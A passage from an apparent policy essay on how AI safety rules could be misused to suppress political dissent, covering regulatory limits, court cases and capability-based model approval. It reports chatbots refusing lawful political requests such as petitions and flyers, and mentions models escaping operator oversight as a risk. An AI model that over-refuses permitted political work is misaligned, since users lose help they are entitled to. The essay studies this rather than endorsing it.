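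In the study, several widely used models gave less help with criticism of five repressive governments than with criticism of five freer ones. "Censorship by proxy" describes DeepSeek's refusals about China reasonably well, since China requires its developers to restrict political content. For Claude's refusals about Thailand, caution and learned associations are at least as likely an explanation. The user gets no flyer in either case, but a company can retrain an overcautious model without defying any government.

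### What a foreign user can do

A regulator outside China who wants to protect local users has to deal with several kinds of restriction:

| Restriction | Can users detect it? | Can they remove it? | Can they avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a hosted service | Often, if an answer vanishes or an error appears | No, but they can run an open-weight model elsewhere | Yes, by changing provider |
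| Refusal in open weights | Yes, with matched requests about different countries | Yes, with the skill and hardware to retrain the model | Yes, by using a retrained version or another model |
| Refusal in a closed model | Yes, but they can't see the cause | No | Yes, if another model is less restrictive |
| Slant from training data | Rarely, unless they compare languages | Only with difficulty | Only partly, because many developers use similar web text |

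Blocking a Chinese company's app removes only the app's own filters. A local business can still download the company's model and build a tutoring service on it, which would then carry the model's restrictions, and the pupils may never learn which model they are using. If the business had to name the model, parents could look up its test results or choose a different tutor.

Before buying a model, public agencies can test it with matched requests in every language its users speak. NIST already compares Chinese and American models, and found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Such tests are useful, but a government that decides which narratives are misleading can also use them against criticism of itself. Comparing how readily a model helps with petitions in different countries carries less of that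 risk, because officials do not have to decide which answer is correct.

Switching to a model that refuses fewer political requests can involve a trade-off. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks, but they were also the most willing to justify or satirise violence against leaders. A regulator that looked only at political refusals would rate these two models best.

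Slanted training data is the hardest problem for users to avoid. All four commercial models in the 37-country comparison showed the pattern, so switching between them would not have solved it. Users who know English can repeat a question in English and compare the answers, but that doesn't help someone who reads only Turkmen.

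## Which limits make a rule harder to turn against dissent

Users can sometimes escape a restriction by switching models, and legislators can make it harder for officials to impose one. In a May 2025 poll described in *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, from the American free speech group FIRE, 69% of respondents were at least moderately worried that AI rules could become a government tool for suppressing criticism of politicians. The poll also found that 41% thought protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech in politics.

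Six limits could make a safety rule harder to use against dissent: narrowly defined hazards, the exclusion of political content from safety law, a penalty for over-refusal, public tests and refusal records, review by an independent court, and expiry dates. Each makes a different misuse harder, but a determined government can get round all of them.

### Narrow hazards and no political content

A narrow rule names a danger that someone can test for without judging opinions. "The model must not give working instructions for producing a listed pathogen" is narrow because a biologist can check the answer, and the user's politics don't affect the result. An official who wants to stop a petition can stretch a rule about "social stability" to cover it, but can't do that with a list of pathogens.

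A narrowly worded rule can still suppress dissent, as a precise ban on insulting the president would. A safety law can therefore also forbid the regulator from testing models on, or penalising them for, how they treat parties, officials, public policy or peaceful assembly. The regulator could still act against a model that helps someone poison a candidate, because the hazard in that case is the poison.

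A government can get round both limits by adding items to the list by decree, or by reading an existing item broadly. It might, for example, call a mass email campaign to a ministry a cyberattack. It can also use a different law. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of the most capable AI models before release, and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to demand a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Anthropic concluded it had to switch both off for everyone, and that the public got Fable 5 back only on 30 June. The reported concern was a way round the models' safeguards, not politics, but a government could also bypass a ban on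 political tests by using a different law.

Narrow lists can also miss new dangers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that a company with a fixed list of safety requirements may spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A legislature could respond by voting quickly on new hazards, which would be slower than a decree but would let opponents see the proposed wording before it took effect.

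### A cost for over-refusal

If a regulator fines only forbidden answers, developers have good reason to refuse anything that looks similar. The regulator could correct this by sending a model matched requests, such as for petitions for and against the same policy, and fining the developer if the model regularly helps with only one of them. That would discourage political restrictions that no official ordered. The regulator should still accept many needless refusals of requests about nerve gas.

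Officials can undermine the limit by choosing easy questions or counting deflections as answers. They can also apply the penalty selectively, fining a company when its model refuses to write the ruling party's leaflets but not when it refuses to write the opposition's. A duty to treat both sides equally is safer than a duty to answer, because it still lets a developer decline all campaign material.

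Companies sometimes reduce refusals even when they face no penalty for refusing. In 2024, researchers at The Future of Free Speech found that six leading chatbots refused more than 40% of 268 prompts on controversial but legal subjects. According to FIRE, the rate was about 25% when they repeated the tests in 2025. Commercial competition may explain the drop, but it would be weak protection in a country where the regulator can take a service off the market.

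### Public tests and refusal records

In the Hangzhou example, replacing ten secret test questions was enough to make a model refuse to help with peaceful petitions. Outsiders would notice that change if the regulator published the questions. But a published test on pathogens might teach readers something dangerous, and developers can train a model to pass any test they have seen.

US export law offers a partial solution. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has for decades published thresholds, such as the strength of encryption that triggers controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An AI regulator could similarly publish the dangerous capabilities it tests for and hide the exact tasks, which may be dangerous to read. That reason for secrecy doesn't apply to questions about petitions or ministers.

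Records of refusals would help with pressure applied outside the official test. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's outputs, from training to deployment. It also wants them to tell users when a law, a company policy or official pressure has influenced an answer, and which country is involved. Meta introduced similar notices for removed posts in 2024, following the Board's advice.

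Such notices are harder to provide for a chatbot. A filter can record which rule it applied, but a refusal trained into a model's weights has no reason attached, and the model's explanation may be wrong. The company would have to record which official demands changed its training examples. It should also publish refusal rates for standard test requests rather than users' conversations, because the police could use a log of people who asked for protest flyers.

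A government can avoid leaving records by phoning the company or classifying its demands. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told the federal centre that assesses AI models to stop issuing public reports, according to De Mooy. The White House then kept the review framework secret and had still not published it by mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

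### Independent courts and expiry dates

An independent court can stop a ministry from having the final word on criticism of itself. How well this works depends largely on who can sue and whether the restriction stays in force during the case. In Singapore, a correction stays up during the appeal. A stronger rule would require the agency to give written reasons for each restriction, let users as well as developers challenge it, and suspend restrictions on political content until the court decides. Lifting the block on a model that might help build a weapon would be reckless, so the agency should be able to keep such a model blocked for a short period while a judge looks at the evidence.

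A determined government can appoint loyal judges, withhold evidence as a state secret or drag out the case. Turkish courts ordered the blocks on Grok's answers, so requiring court approval gave users little protection.

Expiry dates deal with rules that outlive the emergency that justified them, because the government must win a new vote or issue a new order to keep them. A changed parliament can refuse, but legislators may also renew a power out of habit. In 2001 the US Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then extended them repeatedly. It did not stop the government from using one of them to collect phone records in bulk until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, and it let that power lapse in 2020.

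When a rule expires, a company can remove a filter the same day, but refusals trained into a model's weights stay until someone retrains it. An expiry clause could require developers to retest current models and correct any refusals the old rule caused, although nobody could recall the copies of an open-weight model.

### How the rules compare

The table applies the six limits to the main rules in China, Russia, the EU, Britain, Australia and the United States.

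| Rule | Narrow hazards | Politics kept out | Cost for over-refusal | Public tests and records | Independent court | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: 2023 measures and filing standard | No | No | Weak: 5% limit, on questions the company writes | Pass marks, but not the questions | No | No |
| Russia: 2026 AI law | No | No | None reported | Test tasks, under the draft rules | No; a government commission decides | None reported |
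| EU: systemic-risk duty | No | Partly: no banned opinions, but covers elections | Weak: providers must consider free expression | Partly: risk reports and audits | Yes, for formal decisions | For crisis orders only |
| Britain: Online Safety Act | Partly: the false-communications offence requires a knowing lie and intent to harm | No | Weak: services must consider free expression | Partly: trials are public, most removals are not | Yes | No |
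| Australia: 2024 bill (withdrawn) | Partly: harm had to be serious | No | None | Partly: platforms' policies | Yes, for fines | No |
| US: federal purchasing rules | No | No | None | No | Yes | December 2027, for the memo |
| US: FTC proposal | No | No | None | No | Yes | No |
| US: review of frontier models | Partly: cyber capabilities, with a classified threshold | Unknown | None known | No | No defined appeal | None known |

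China's standard is the only one of these rules with a numerical limit on refusals. The democracies rely mainly on courts, which help fined companies more than users whose requests are refused.

Counting a rule's limits isn't a good way to measure its safety, because some limits depend on others. If Russia publishes its test tasks, journalists may find a political question among them, but developers still won't have an independent judge to complain to. Britain's offence defines harm broadly and has no expiry date, but a court can keep it fairly narrow by insisting on proof that the defendant knowingly lied.

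### Does drafting matter?

A sceptic could argue that these limits matter little. Only a government that wants to silence critics will repurpose a safety rule, and such a government can amend the rule or pass a new one. Careful wording may delay it for a few weeks, but institutions such as courts, a free press and elections decide whether it succeeds. Events in Russia support this view. Its parliament added a new crime of false information within days of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the words "knowingly false" did not protect Igor Korotkov.

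However, political restrictions can arise without the government seeking them. A police officer in Arkhangelsk can apply a false-news law too broadly without instructions from Moscow, and a developer afraid of a fine may refuse lawful petitions that no official has objected to. Precise wording helps in both cases because it leaves less room for interpretation and guesswork.

Some governments cannot rewrite the law when they want to. Australia's government, for example, could not get its misinformation bill through the Senate. Such a government may still be able to reinterpret a vague existing law by sending new guidance to a regulator or changing a test, which is quicker than passing a law and much harder for opponents to notice.

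Rules are also easier to misuse when a system for enforcing them already exists. Russia passed its AI law in July 2026 but doesn't expect to register the first models until spring 2027, because officials first have to write the procedures and tests. In China, officials who want models to refuse a new kind of request can use a filing system that already has examiners, question banks and monthly updates. A country that builds such a system to test answers about pathogens also gives a later government most of what it needs to test political answers.

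The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports the sceptic, because the Commerce Department needed no AI law or testing agency. It relied on a 2018 export statute, and lawyers disagree about whether that statute covers a foreigner's use of a model on an American server. But an export ban is a crude way to control speech. It can take a model away from users or frighten a company into changing it, but it gives officials no way to check thousands of answers.

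Rasser thinks the June episode shows that the United States needs a proper review agency, because without one, officials act on unverified claims from companies and use emergency powers in secret. I expect an agency with published rules would be harder to misuse, but only if it replaces the emergency powers. If Congress leaves those powers in place, a hostile administration can choose whichever procedure suits it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* addresses this by proposing disclosure and court review for any restriction on an AI model, whichever law the government uses.

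Courts also need legal limits to enforce. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", which followed a dispute over limits on the military's use of Anthropic's models. According to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*, she found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech and had skipped safeguards that Congress had written into the statute. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* shows that the Pentagon's own records cited the company's "hostile manner through the press". The retaliation finding rests on the Constitution, so only the second finding depended on careful drafting of the statute.

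The case concerned a company's public statements, not a chatbot's answers, and the administration was still fighting Anthropic in court in August. Even so, it suggests that a rule's wording matters most where judges are independent and officials are tempted to go too far. Better wording will rarely protect a defendant if judges follow the government, but it may still reduce the guesswork that makes developers overcautious.

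### Requests and threats

Officials can avoid all of a statute's safeguards by making an informal request to a company. US courts have dealt with this since the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*. Rhode Island had set up a commission on "morality in youth" that could not ban books or prosecute anyone. It sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and gave the lists to the police. One wholesaler stopped circulating the listed books whenever he received a notice, and a police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done.

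The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, although no official had formally banned anything. It let four publishers sue even though the notices had gone to the distributor, recognising that a distributor has less reason than a publisher to fight for any single book. The same weak incentive leads a developer to give up a petition.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that a New York regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten punishment to suppress its views. An appeals court later held that the regulator was immune from paying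 the group damages.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, shows how hard such pressure is to prove. Two states and five social media users sued to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to remove posts, including posts about COVID-19. The Supreme Court rejected the case 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. The users had not shown that a particular official's pressure was likely to cause future restrictions on their posts, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating.

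A chatbot user would have an even harder time, because a vague answer may not look like a restriction. The developer knows about the official's call but may stay silent to keep its contracts. If companies had to disclose government requests, as the Oversight Board recommends, users would have some of the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked.

Government pressure already affects how AI companies release models. In June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The request concerned access, not political content, but the Center for American Progress fears that officials could also secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. Under *Vullo*, it would almost certainly be unlawful for officials to threaten to block a model unless the company stopped it from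 criticising the president, but a challenger would have to prove that they made the threat.

These cases don't help users abroad. After India's government accused Google of breaking the law with Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi, Google restricted the chatbot's factual answers about him for much of 2024, according to FIRE. An Indian user challenging the restriction would have had to rely on Indian law.

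### Salib's argument about model outputs

The First Amendment may protect chatbot users less than these cases suggest, because courts have not settled whether a model's outputs count as speech. Salib (2024) argues that they should not. Some of the worst dangers of AI come from what models write, such as instructions for a biological weapon, so an effective safety law has to limit outputs. If those outputs were fully protected speech, judges might strike down the limits.

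Salib's legal argument rests on the claim that nobody communicates through a model's output. The developer builds a system that can write almost anything, usually without a particular message in mind. The user asks for the text but doesn't write it, and the model has no constitutional rights. Salib therefore places outputs in less protected categories, closer to listening or to a loudspeaker than to a person's own speech.

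One reply is that developers do shape what their models express. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, compares them to newspaper publishers, who set an editorial direction without writing every story. The comparison works best for a company that deliberately gives its model an outlook, and is less convincing when an answer surprises the company. It also protects the developer's choices, which may include refusing the user's petition.

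The user's right to receive information is a stronger reply. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American readers, so it didn't need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. A chatbot user can make a similar claim even if the chatbot's answer isn't any person's speech. Salib accepts that listeners have some protection, so the dispute is partly about how much protection they have.

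Others doubt that safety law needs such a broad exception. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* points out that incitement, true threats and obscenity are already unprotected. Most other laws aimed at a chatbot's message would face the same strict test that California's AB 2839 failed. Few laws pass it, but a ban on working instructions for a listed pathogen would have a much better chance than a ban on "harmful information". Courts have also allowed some liability for dangerous instructions. In 1997 an appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had used. But the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals, which an AI developer would normally deny.

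Salib's position would make it easier to control weapons instructions, but it would weaken a challenge to a law that stopped chatbots from criticising the president. People could still write their own criticism, but they would lose a chatbot's help, which matters most to those who can't write well or afford a lawyer. A court could reduce this danger by giving AI outputs less protection in general while still forbidding the government to discriminate between viewpoints.

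Few courts have considered whether the First Amendment protects AI output. One of the first judges to do so doubted that "words strung together by an LLM" were speech, a view that TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) strongly criticises. Mei (2026) concludes in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that existing doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, but regards this as a problem. Companies can use the same doctrine to challenge disclosure duties as compelled speech. In the United States, strong protection for outputs could therefore help developers defeat two of the six limits, refusal records and penalties for over-refusal.

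### Approval based on dangerous capabilities

The hardest case is a rule that lets officials keep a model off the market because of what it can do. The danger may be real, and a release is hard to undo once people have copied the model. But such a rule resembles China's filing system in one important respect, since a company needs official permission to operate.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over how fast the most advanced models progress. Under the second principle, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks". The government could block a model's release, or even its internal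 training, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei would require such decisions to follow a defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

The phrase "other key national security risks" would be the easiest part to turn against dissent. Officials could argue that a model threatens national security if it helps people organise large protests, and then test it with requests for flyers and marching routes. The proposal doesn't call for this, but its wording doesn't rule it out.

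Amodei's earlier version, from June 2026, was narrower. It limited the blocking power to four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. Legislators could adopt his closed list of risks and add new ones by vote. They would still have to define "loss of control" carefully, or an official might apply it to a model that refuses a government order. A definition that covers only models escaping their operator's oversight would exclude that case.

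The power to block a model gives officials leverage even if every test is technical. An official could privately tell a company that its cybersecurity results look doubtful and that a less critical chatbot would have an easier review. Requiring written findings would make this harder, because the agency would have to connect each condition to a test result. De Mooy also proposes a maximum review period, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. If the government suspects a weapons risk, a judge should be able to extend the block quickly under that power, since automatic release could be disastrous.

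If a test is secret, someone outside the agency, such as a court-appointed expert with a security clearance, should be able to confirm that it contains no political questions. The cybersecurity tests under Trump's June order are classified, according to Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right*, which otherwise supports the review and wants to make it mandatory. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed hacking test could help attackers.

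Outside testers would reduce the agency's control only if it couldn't choose them for their loyalty. If the agency can withdraw a tester's licence without giving reasons, the tester will probably learn to deliver the results the agency wants. Published licensing criteria and a right of appeal would help. Letting developers choose among several testers would also help, though a developer might then choose the most lenient one.

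Embedded evaluators would have much the same access to a company as its employees. They could discover that officials had asked the company to make its AI refuse political questions, or they could pass on such requests themselves. A law could limit them to checking safety practices, forbid them to give instructions about how the AI answers political questions, and require a record of their requests.

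The two principles on pace have less to do with speech. A waiting period before a powerful model helps build its successor doesn't depend on what either model writes about the government. Officials could still punish a company by delaying it and letting a friendlier competitor proceed. They would have less room to do that if the law set the same waiting period for every company than if they decided case by case. Thresholds based on a model's capabilities require more judgment, so a company would need to know the threshold before training begins and be able to challenge the measurement in court.
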